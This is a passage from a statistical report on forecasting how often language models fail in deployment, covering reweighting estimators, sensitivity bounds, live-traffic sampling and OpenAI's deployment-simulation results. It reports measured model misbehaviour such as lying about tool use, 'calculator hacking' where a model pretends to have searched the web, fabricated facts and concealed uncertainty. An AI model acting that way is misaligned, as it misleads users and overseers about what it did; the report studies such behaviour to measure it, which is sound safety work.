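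The previous model's rate is a demanding baseline. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were closer than that baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. The live rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the categories, and the forecasts did better in 8 of those. A developer whose AIPW estimate cannot beat the previous model's rate has little reason to publish it, unless the new model or its users have changed a lot.

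A backtest should also include checking where the errors come from. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

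With AIPW, a developer can separate these causes by running the old model on a sample of live prompts in the test environment and labelling the responses. The failure rate on this sample differs from the AIPW estimate because of the reweighting and the outcome model, and from the production rate because of the environment.

The spread of past errors can also give a rough interval for the next estimate. When Sheahan and Carroll predicted production rates from public WildChat conversations, 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11. Their predictions were worst for agentic failures, so the developer should check each kind of failure separately. If nominal 95% intervals miss the live rate in four or more of 20 independent categories, they are almost certainly too narrow. Past errors are less informative when a new model brings new tools or users. A developer who adjusts the procedure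 after a backtest needs to test it again on another release.

### What to report, and when to decline

A published estimate should come with enough detail for a reader to see which data produced it:

- the definition of a failure, the period and the traffic covered
- the number of evaluation prompts and failures, who or what assigned the labels, and how many prompts the developer dropped
- the weighting, outcome-model and AIPW estimates, with the size of the AIPW correction
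- the interval and the method used to calculate it
- for each group of prompts, its share of live traffic, evaluation prompts, failures and upper limit
- the average weight, worst imbalance, largest weight, k̂ and effective sample size
- the range of estimates across embeddings, folds and seeds
- every backtest result, including the worst one

Official statisticians already decline to publish some rates. The US National Center for Health Statistics (2023) uses a minimum sample size and the width of the confidence interval relative to the rate to judge whether a rate is fit to publish. Its parent agency, the CDC, suppresses unreliable estimates or marks them with an asterisk.

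A reasonable rule for failure rates is to withhold the point estimate if any of these is true:

- a group that makes up at least 1% of live traffic has no evaluation prompts
- the rule of three allows a group with no observed failures to add more than the whole estimate
- one failure contributes more than a tenth of the estimate
- the upper limit of the interval is more than ten times the lower limit
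- k̂ is above its limit, or the remaining imbalance could change the estimate by more than half
- the procedure failed its most recent backtest

The exact thresholds are matters of judgement, but the developer should choose them before seeing the estimate. Otherwise the developer could easily find a reason to withhold an embarrassing number and publish a flattering one. For the same reason, the developer should disclose every estimate it withholds and the condition that estimate failed.

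The three-type example breaks this rule whether or not the model fails on an ordinary prompt. If it fails on none, ordinary prompts could still add 291 to the estimate of 39. If it fails on one, that failure accounts for 71% of the estimate. The evaluation set would need about 17,000 ordinary prompts for one such failure to add less than a tenth of the true rate.

A developer who withholds the point estimate can still publish the upper limit. In the example with no ordinary failures, that would be "below about 380 per 100,000", assuming that the weights are correct and that prompts fail equally often in evaluation and deployment. If either assumption is in doubt, the limit needs to be raised to allow for how wrong that assumption could be.

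## Bounds when the assumptions fail

A developer whose estimate fails the checks can still give a range for the failure rate. The range has to allow for live traffic that has no counterpart in the evaluation set, and for differences between prompts that the embedding doesn't capture. When the true rate is around 58 per 100,000, a range calculated without any assumptions is almost always too wide to use. To narrow it, the developer has to make assumptions and defend them.

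### Trimming and capping the weights

Trimming live prompts whose density ratio is above 4 removes all the ordinary prompts from the three-type example. The failure rate on the remaining 3% of traffic is 1,300 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 250. The standard error falls from 75% of the rate to 19%, but the rate is 22 times the deployment failure rate because it excludes ordinary prompts. A developer could accurately publish it as the failure rate on sensitive and adversarial traffic.

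*Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) makes the same criticism of overlap weights, which gradually reduce the influence of poorly covered cases instead of dropping them. The population that the trimmed estimate covers is also hard to describe when the features are embeddings, because readers cannot picture a group like "live prompts with a ratio below 4".

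D'Amour and colleagues also prove a limit on how much data trimming can keep. Suppose the best possible classifier for telling live prompts from evaluation prompts is wrong about 1% of an equal mix of the two. Then at most 10% of the prompts in the mix can have a density ratio between 1/9 and 9.

Capping, also called clipping, keeps every prompt but replaces any ratio above a limit B with B. The table shows how capping affects the weighting estimator in the example, using the true ratios and 5,000 evaluation prompts. All figures are per 100,000.

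| Cap | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 47 | −11 | 19 | 22 |
| 1 | 43 | −15 | 12 | 19 |

Setting the cap at 1 cuts the typical error by more than half, but only because ordinary prompts happen to fail so rarely that almost leaving them out of the estimate makes little difference. If they failed 0.1% of the time instead of 0.02%, the true rate would be 136 and the capped estimate would average 59. A 95% interval of typical width centred on 59 would run from 17 to 101 and exclude the true rate.

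Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, found the same problem in a simulation of a treatment effect. Following a common practice, they chose the threshold that gave the shortest AIPW interval. As overlap got worse, the interval moved away from the true effect. The estimator used the exact treatment probabilities, so badly estimated weights did not cause the error.

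The bias from capping has a simple limit. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows that the capped estimate is too low by an amount between 0 and

M × (1 − average capped weight)

where M is the largest possible outcome. With a cap of 2, the average capped weight in the example is 0.43. If M is 1, the missing amount could be as much as 57,000 per 100,000. M can also be the highest failure rate among the prompts whose weights were capped. If none of the 1,000 ordinary prompts fails, the rule of three puts that rate below 0.3%, which reduces the limit to 171.

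A developer can also estimate the capped ratio directly. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) does this with a version of the least-squares method and proves a finite-sample error bound. The bound applies to the error in estimating the capped ratio, so the bias from capping is an additional error.

Capping biases AIPW less, because the outcome model still makes predictions for the prompts whose weights were reduced. The bias is the part of the outcome model's error that the capped weights do not correct. With the first outcome model from earlier and a cap of 2, the estimate is 17 per 100,000 too high.

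### Worst-case bounds for uncovered traffic

Suppose 5% of live prompts are in a language that the evaluation set doesn't include, and the other 95% have the same mixture of types as before. Let q be the uncovered share, θ_c the failure rate on covered traffic and θ_u the failure rate on uncovered traffic. Then

θ = (1 − q) θ_c + q θ_u

The labels provide no information about θ_u, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The uncovered traffic could therefore contribute from 0 to 5,000 failures per 100,000, which puts the deployment failure rate between 55 and 5,055 per 100,000. More labels of the same kind would not narrow this range.

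Bounds of this kind go back to work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) applies them to treatment effects when overlap fails. The method estimates the effect where the data allow it and uses worst-case bounds elsewhere. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the width of the bounds equals the share of the population without overlap. A stricter threshold for overlap widens the bounds but reduces sampling error. The method lets an analyst try many thresholds and report the narrowest interval without losing validity.

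This works well when the effect is large. If a treatment changes survival by 20 percentage points, a 5% gap in coverage cannot reverse the conclusion. For a rare failure, the range is narrower than the rate itself only if the uncovered share is below 0.058% of traffic. Varying the threshold doesn't help in the three-type example. Counting ordinary prompts as uncovered would remove most of the sampling error but make the range 97,000 per 100,000 wide. With the easily recognised test suites described earlier, where trimming left at most 16% of traffic, the range would be at least 84,000 per 100,000 wide.

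### Assumptions that narrow the range

A developer usually knows something about the uncovered traffic. The table shows how much each of several assumptions would help in the example where 5% of the traffic is uncovered.

| Assumption about the uncovered prompts | Most they could add, per 100,000 | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | |
| They fail no more often than adversarial prompts (10%) | 500 | Safety training may work badly in the missing language |
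| They fail no more often than sensitive prompts (1%) | 50 | Some of them may be adversarial |
| They fail as often as covered traffic | 3 | The developer has no evidence for it |

Many people would accept that ordinary prompts fail no more often than adversarial ones. If the evaluation set had no ordinary prompts, this assumption would narrow the range to 39 to about 9,700 failures per 100,000. Assuming that ordinary prompts fail no more often than sensitive ones would lower the upper end to about 1,000, which is still 17 times the true rate.

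Even these orderings can fail. An attacker's prompt often gets a short refusal, which has little room for an invented fact, while the answer to an ordinary question about an obscure town may contain several invented facts. The failure rate measured on test prompts also cannot safely be used as an upper bound on the rate in production. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content on OpenAI's challenging prompts but did produce some in production.

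Another option is to assume that similar prompts have similar failure rates. Ma and colleagues assume that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between two cases. They apply the worst case allowed by this assumption only where overlap is poor and use ordinary confidence intervals elsewhere, which gives much shorter intervals than using the worst case everywhere. Because L is unknown, they increase it until the conclusion no longer holds, then compare that value with how quickly the outcome changes where there are data.

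Suppose the developer wants to show that the deployment failure rate is below 200 per 100,000, and the uncovered 5% of prompts are one step from the sensitive prompts on the risk score used earlier. Covered traffic contributes 55 failures per 100,000 prompts, so the uncovered prompts can fail at most 2.9% of the time. Sensitive prompts fail 1% of the time, so the claim holds only if L is at most 0.019 per step. But the failure rate rises by 0.09 in the one step from sensitive to adversarial prompts, nearly five times as fast, so the developer shouldn't make the claim.

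Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for language models. A jailbreak can add a few words that barely change the prompt's embedding but turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Differences in meaning that matter little for safety can also change the embedding a lot.

### Information missing from the embedding

Even with perfect overlap in the embeddings, the estimate can be wrong because two prompts with the same embedding may have different chances of failure. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) distinguish two causes. The text may lack a relevant fact, such as who wrote the prompt, or the embedding may lose a relevant fact that the text contains.

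Let w and μ be the density ratio and failure function given all the relevant information, and let w_h and μ_h be the versions given only the embedding h(x). Lin and colleagues study the doubly robust objective that uses only the embedding:

θ_h = E_Q[μ_h] + E_P[w_h (Y − μ_h)]

This is the AIPW formula with averages over the full distributions. (They state it for any loss, and here the loss is the failure label.) Even if the developer estimates w_h and μ_h perfectly, the result differs from the deployment failure rate by

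θ − θ_h = E_P[(w − w_h)(μ − μ_h)]

Omitted information therefore causes bias only if it affects failure and is also more common in one distribution than in the other. The formula comes from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who derived it for a wide class of averages and causal effects. They also rewrite it as a bound:

|θ − θ_h| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

| Term | Definition | Meaning |
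|---|---|---|
| σ² | E_P[(Y − μ_h)²] | How badly the embedding predicts the labels |
| ν² | E_P[w_h²] | How uneven the weights are, given the embedding |
| C_Y² | E_P[(μ − μ_h)²] / σ² | Share of the remaining variation in labels that the omitted information explains |
| C_D² | (E_P[w²] − E_P[w_h²]) / E_P[w_h²] | Proportional increase in the average squared weight if the omitted information were included |
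| ρ | Correlation between μ − μ_h and w − w_h | How closely the two errors go together |

The developer can estimate σ and ν from the data, but has to assume values for ρ, C_Y and C_D because they depend on the omitted information. The product |ρ| C_Y C_D is the strength of that information.

The two papers define ρ differently. Chernozhukov and colleagues use an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. Lin and colleagues define ρ as the square of that correlation, but then square it again in their bound on the squared bias. This is probably a slip in notation, but if the true correlation were 0.5, following it literally would make the bound on the bias half as large as it should be. Setting |ρ| to 1, the most cautious choice, avoids the problem.

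### The MATH experiment

Lin and colleagues tested the approach on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the two altered versions mentioned earlier, which come from the MATH-Perturb benchmark. The simple version changes only surface details, and the hard version changes the logic. The researchers treated MATH as the labelled distribution and each altered version as the target. They evaluated GPT-4.1, which they expected had seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones.

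They built the density ratio and the outcome model from six representations of the text. Two were lexicons, which describe a text by the categories its words belong to. Three were older neural networks (BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM), and the last was GPT-4.1 itself. They also had labels for the altered problems, so they could compare the doubly robust estimate with the true performance. The estimate overstated performance, especially on the hard version.

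They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted information until the worst-case performance matched the true performance. The hard version needed much larger values with every representation. On that version, GPT-4.1's representation had the narrowest range of values and the lowest upper limit, which suggests that it omitted the least information.

The overlap figures are the most worrying result for a developer. On the hard version, GPT-4.1's representation gave a much larger ν² than most of the others. All the others except one lexicon gave values close to 1, which means an effective sample size close to 100%, or almost perfect overlap, although the benchmark's designers had deliberately changed the logic of every problem. The representations with values close to 1 included MiniLM, which Guerdan and colleagues used for their embeddings. A developer should therefore calculate ν²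 with a strong representation as well as a weaker one. If the strong one gives a much larger value, the weaker one is probably missing a real difference.

The remaining lexicon, Empath, gave a large negative estimate of ν², which is an average of squares and can't be negative. This probably happened because of the formula Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend for estimating it, 2E_Q[ŵ] − E_P[ŵ²], which equals ν² when the ratios are right but can be negative when they are badly wrong. A negative value is a clear sign that the developer should not use those ratios.

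The experiment doesn't show that a developer could have chosen the right strength in advance. Lin and colleagues used the target labels to find it, and any bound will include the truth if the assumed strength is high enough. The bound may also not apply at all if GPT-4.1 had memorised the original problems. The omitted fact would then be whether the model had seen a problem before, which would be true of nearly every original problem and of no altered one. Without overlap in the omitted fact, C_D has no finite value. The same happens when every evaluation prompt is one that an earlier model failed on.

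### Choosing the strength of the omitted information

Benchmarking uses known features as a guide to unknown ones. The developer hides a feature, refits both models and measures how much worse they get. Chernozhukov and colleagues define the two changes as

G_Y = σ²(without the feature)/σ² − 1

G_D = ν²/ν²(without the feature) − 1

If the omitted information is as strong as the hidden feature, then C_Y² = G_Y and C_D² = G_D/(1 − G_D). Lin and colleagues suggest comparing the embedding with a richer one or, if none is available, removing features from the current one.

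If the developer hides the difference between sensitive and adversarial prompts in the three-type example, G_Y is 0.032, G_D is 0.00036 and the strength is about 0.0034 with |ρ| set to 1. Omitting other information of the same strength could bias the estimate by up to 160 per 100,000. Hiding the difference between ordinary and sensitive prompts instead would move the estimate from 58 to 617. Because the result depends heavily on which feature is hidden, the developer should report results for several.

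Chernozhukov and colleagues applied this to a study of how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, affects people's savings. Omitted information as strong as income could have overturned the result, but information a quarter as strong could not. None of the observed features had a |ρ| above 0.5, so setting |ρ| to 1 may often be too cautious. But omitted information could be stronger than the features a developer has measured. For example, if people chose test prompts for their difficulty, difficulty may matter more than any topic label.

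They also propose a summary called the robustness value, which doesn't require choosing a strength. It is the smallest share of the remaining variation, in both the outcome and the weights, that omitted information would have to explain to overturn a result. For the pension study it was about 5%, after allowing for sampling error. For the three-type example it is only 0.12%, even without allowing for sampling error, so omitted information that weak could account for the whole estimated failure rate.

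### Why the bound is loose for rare failures

In the three-type example, σ is about 0.22 and ν is about 2.17. Their product is 0.475, or 47,500 per 100,000, so a strength of only 0.01 allows a bias of about 475 per 100,000, eight times the failure rate. The range would be −417 to 533, but a rate cannot be negative. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that their bound can be too wide when the outcome has natural limits, and recommend cutting it off at the worst-case bounds, which leaves a range of 0 to 533.

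When Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, a strength of about 0.06 worked best on a hate-speech dataset and about 0.8 on a dataset of emotional tone. These values suggest that 0.01 is not a cautious assumption, although they don't measure the omitted information. A strength of 0.06 would allow a bias of about 2,850 per 100,000 here.

The bound is wide partly because σ reflects the evaluation set, where 5.3% of responses fail. The bound also combines the largest errors in the failure function with the largest errors in the weights, even when they occur on different prompts. In the earlier example, 99% of evaluation prompts and 1% of live prompts have an exam-style layout, and the model is assumed to fail half as often on prompts without it. Leaving out layout biases the estimate by 29 per 100,000, but the bound is about 7,500 per 100,000 when |ρ| is set to 1 and the other terms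 take their true values. The gap is this large partly because layout changes the failure rate most for adversarial prompts and the weights most for ordinary ones.

Applying the bound to each type of prompt separately and adding the results gives 29 per 100,000, which equals the true bias. With a strength of 0.01 within every type, the allowed bias falls from 475 to 17 per 100,000. Chernozhukov and colleagues similarly calculate bounds for each income group in the pension study. A developer should do the same with topics or bands of the density ratio. However, σ for ordinary prompts depends on their failure rate, which the evaluation set hardly measures. If that rate were 0.3%, the rule-of-three limit, the allowed bias would be 56 per 100,000.

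An older approach, the marginal sensitivity model, suits rare failures better because its bound is proportional to the estimate. It assumes that the omitted information never changes any prompt's density ratio by more than a factor of Λ. Every failure's weight is then wrong by at most that factor, so

θ_h/Λ ≤ θ ≤ Λ θ_h

With Λ = 2, the range is 29 to 117 per 100,000. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that this assumption is much stronger than theirs, because it has to hold for every prompt, not just on average. In one of their examples, the omitted information has almost no effect on the average, but no finite Λ is large enough. In the layout example, Λ would have to be 99, and the range would be 0.6 to about 5,800. The developer needs a good reason to believe Λ is small.

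The bound from Chernozhukov and colleagues is still useful for common failures. If the model fails on 20% of prompts and ν² is 1.2, a strength of 0.01 allows a bias of only about 0.4 percentage points. The bound can also support a modest claim about a rare failure. Suppose a developer only needs to show that fewer than 1% of responses fail, and no ordinary evaluation prompt has failed. The upper limit from sampling error is about 380 per 100,000. Adding 475 for omitted information gives 855, which is still below 1%, but a strength of 0.014 would raise the total above 1%.

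## Testing on live prompts instead

Every estimate so far has needed a sample of live prompts, either to average the outcome model's predictions or to fit the density ratio. A developer who has such a sample and can run the new model on it can take the simpler approach of generating responses to the live prompts and labelling those. In the three-type example, this is more precise than reweighting for the same number of labels, and it doesn't require estimating a density ratio. OpenAI has used this approach to forecast failure rates for several releases, and its errors were usually modest but occasionally very large.

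### The same labels spent on live prompts

If the developer labels responses to 5,000 random live prompts instead of 5,000 evaluation prompts, the share that fails is an unbiased estimate of the deployment failure rate, with a standard error of √(0.000584/5,000), or 34 per 100,000. No real developer knows the failure function and the density ratio exactly, but even with both known, AIPW had a standard error of 44 per 100,000.

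The random sample would contain only about three failures, because nearly all the labels would go to responses that were unlikely to fail. A screening model, such as a safety classifier, can help the developer choose which responses to label. Suppose it flags 1% of live traffic, and that 1% contains 80% of the failures. Then the language model fails on 4.7% of flagged prompts and 0.012% of the rest. The developer labels the responses to 2,500 prompts from each group, multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the two results. The standard error falls to 22 per 100,000 prompts.

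The best split is uneven. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes the classical solution, Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within that group. Here that means labelling about 820 flagged prompts and 4,180 unflagged ones, for a standard error of 18.

| How the developer spends 5,000 labels | Standard error (per 100,000) | Typical 95% interval (per 100,000) |
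|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts, reweighted with the true ratios | 44 | 26 to 380 |
| Random live prompts | 34 | 12 to 175 |
| 2,500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged live prompts | 22 | 39 to 180 |
| 820 flagged and 4,180 unflagged live prompts | 18 | 33 to 126 |

The interval for random prompts assumes three failures. The others are gamma intervals for the most likely case, in which no ordinary evaluation prompt, or no unflagged live prompt, fails. The even split raises the lower limit a lot but does not reduce the upper limit, because a single unflagged failure would add 40 per 100,000 to the estimate. A developer who mainly wants to rule out a high failure rate should therefore use most of the labels on unflagged live prompts.

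Screening needs a large pool of live prompts. The even split needs about 250,000, because only 1% of prompts are flagged, and the better split needs about 82,000. Screening them mostly takes computing power, which developers can usually get more easily than labels.

A judge that reads the responses can screen better than a classifier that reads only the prompts. The judge from the earlier example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. With the best split, people would label about 430 flagged responses and 4,570 unflagged ones, drawn from about 285,000 that the judge had read, and the standard error would fall to about 12. The judge's errors reduce precision somewhat but cause no bias, because people label both flagged and unflagged responses.

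### Why known sampling probabilities help

Let π(x) be the probability that the developer picks live prompt x for labelling. With N live prompts in the pool, the AIPW estimator becomes

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ_pool μ̂(X) + (1/N) Σ_labelled [Y − μ̂(X)] / π(X)

The labelled prompts now come from a distribution proportional to π(x)Q(x), so the density ratio is proportional to 1/π(x). The developer chose π, so they know the ratio exactly, for the full text of the prompt and not just its embedding. In the bias formula, ŵ − w is zero for every prompt, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the outcome model is. Overlap holds as long as every live prompt has some chance of selection, and the developer can limit the largest weight through the choice of π. The labels also describe live prompts, so it no longer matters whether evaluation prompts are harder than live ones with similar embeddings.

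The outcome model still has two uses. It reduces the variance, as before, although not by much for rare failures. If a model failed on 20% of prompts and the outcome model explained half the variation in the labels, a large pool would let the developer reach the same precision with about half as many labels. It can also help to choose π. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed collecting labels where a prediction model is uncertain and relying on its predictions elsewhere, while keeping the confidence intervals valid. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives their rule for estimating an average:

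π(x) ∝ √E[(Y − μ̂(x))² | x]

If the outcome model is accurate, the right-hand side is √(μ(1 − μ)). In the three-type example, this rule would allocate 5,000 labels to about 4,060 ordinary prompts, 850 sensitive ones and 90 adversarial ones, giving a standard error of 24. The evaluation set has 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 prompts of these types respectively, which is close to the reverse.

The square root matters when the same prompt sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, gives the ideal sampling distribution as proportional to the failure probability μ(x) itself. That is correct if each input either always fails or never does. Otherwise, sampling in proportion to μ(x) puts too much weight on the prompts most likely to fail. In the example, it gives a standard error of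 34, the same as choosing prompts at random.

The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance, and estimating them from a small pilot is risky. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. The risk is greater when failures are rare. A pilot of 500 unflagged prompts has a 94% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would assign every remaining label to flagged prompts.

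Several methods guard against this. *TS-Neyman* samples from the range of plausible variances instead of relying on one estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) forms the groups and sets the allocation using a different model's uncertainty, so it needs no labelled pilot. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adds protection against poor estimates of uncertainty. The simplest safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample from the original distribution, which limits the largest weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses this approach.

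The developer can still use the 265 failures in the evaluation labels to train the screening model or the outcome model. If that model is wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of this approach is the one by Williams and colleagues, who call it deployment simulation. They used a uniform random sample of traffic with no screening, in five steps:

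1. Sample user turns at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, keep everything up to that turn and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze a grading procedure for each category, and report the share of responses it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same procedure on the new model's real traffic and compare.

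The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's own deployment and were used to check the forecasts. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response. Both the forecasts and the production rates relied on its grades, so the two could agree even if it made the same errors in both.

The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release. Both sets were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until 21 April.

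The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content described earlier (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's challenging prompts. Without the three extremism cases, which the challenging prompts could not have predicted, it was right in 9 of 10 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, it was right in 20, compared with 16.

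Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
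| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts and the measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Lying about tools more than tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. The simulation also predicted a fall in fabricated facts, but they became more common.

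Overall, the forecasts did not beat the baseline, which was the previous model's rate (p = 0.66 in the preregistered test). Three categories largely decided the average score. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted almost as heavily in its favour. The researchers had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse. Before they corrected this mistake, the simulation had the better average score, though not by a significant margin.

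The forecasts did better against rates that the researchers had derived from the challenging prompts, and were more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected an error in that baseline too after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. A developer can reasonably conclude that replaying traffic is worthwhile when a new model behaves differently from the last one. Otherwise, last month's rate is about as accurate and requires no replay.

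### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the prompts changed between the two deployments, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 again on its own traffic. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its failure rate when it answers GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own traffic, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

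r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the full forecast error. The first bracket measures the effect of the change in prompts, and the second the effect of the environment. These effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from what serves users. They have since fixed this. Reweighting cannot correct labels from an unrealistic environment either.

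OpenAI later changed how it makes the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new and old models on the same traffic, so that biases common to both cancel. By then, the median error due to the environment was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much since making them.

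Readers should therefore treat the absolute rates with caution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated harassment at about 56 per 100,000 responses. Three months later, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. But the direct comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment, so most of that drop probably comes from changes in measurement.

Agentic work is the hardest to replay, because a response may depend on files, websites and tools that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools instead. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked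 it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. In the same kind of test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

These tests used coding work by OpenAI's own staff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more high-severity misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 showed, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that internal results do not directly measure safety among outside users.

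### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot use OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat estimates were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

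Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to the one in deployment, although nobody had seen that behaviour when users wrote the prompts.

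Neither publication describes reweighting WildChat, even though OpenAI has the labelled responses, live prompts and measured production rates needed to test AIPW properly on a moderate shift between two sets of real conversations. The possible gain is limited, since perfect weights would presumably reduce the average error to about 1.75, the figure for recent traffic. Reweighting could correct for the greetings and short conversations, but not for the absence of agentic ones.

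Outside evaluators also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. Hiding it raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model had worked out before it answered.

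### Privacy and access

Replaying conversations exposes what users wrote to a new model, a grader and perhaps some people. OpenAI first removes identifying information and uses only conversations from users who allow it. Both steps can affect the estimate. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details made some responses look like fabricated facts. Users who opt out may also differ from those who don't, and OpenAI can't measure how from the second group's conversations alone.

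Reweighting may be useful if a developer is allowed to compute topics or embeddings for all its traffic but to replay only part of it. The developer can then weight the replayed part to match the whole. The replayed prompts should resemble the full traffic far more closely than safety-test prompts do, so the density ratios would be moderate.

Reweighting could also help outside evaluators. The balancing weights described earlier use only the average of each feature across live prompts. A developer could publish those averages, or the share of its traffic on each topic, without releasing any conversations. An outside evaluator could then run the model on WildChat and reweight the results to match the published figures.

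### Very rare harms

A uniform sample cannot measure failures that hardly ever occur in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. New kinds of misbehaviour must occur somewhat more often, because the audit has to detect them. The researchers assumed it would find anything that occurred at least 10 times in 700,000 responses. For up to ten new types to all reach that count with near certainty, each needed a true rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 cases on average.

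They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for it, as in the screening example, but have not yet done so. Screening alone would not be enough for the rarest harms. If a screen flags 1% of traffic and catches 80% of failures that occur once in 10 million prompts, the developer would still need to test about 125,000 flagged prompts to expect one failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, so they don't have to wait for one to occur. They estimate μ(x) for every test prompt, convert it to a score, −log(−log μ), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that the top scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend that line to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast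 the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten.

Their method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A language model wrote the prompts in that experiment, and all of them requested dangerous information, so the results do not show how well the method would work on mixed traffic.

Measuring a very small μ(x) takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by building an unsafe version of the model, sampling harmful responses from it and reweighting them. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The method estimates μ(x) for one prompt at a time, so a developer would still have to average over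 live prompts to get θ.

### Traffic that changes and users who adapt

Past prompts may not represent future ones, whether the developer replays them or uses them to fit density ratios. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask. Williams and colleagues drew prompts from long periods, such as seven weeks of GPT-5.2 traffic, to try to cover seasonal variation. They later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better, because the rates changed so much within a single deployment.

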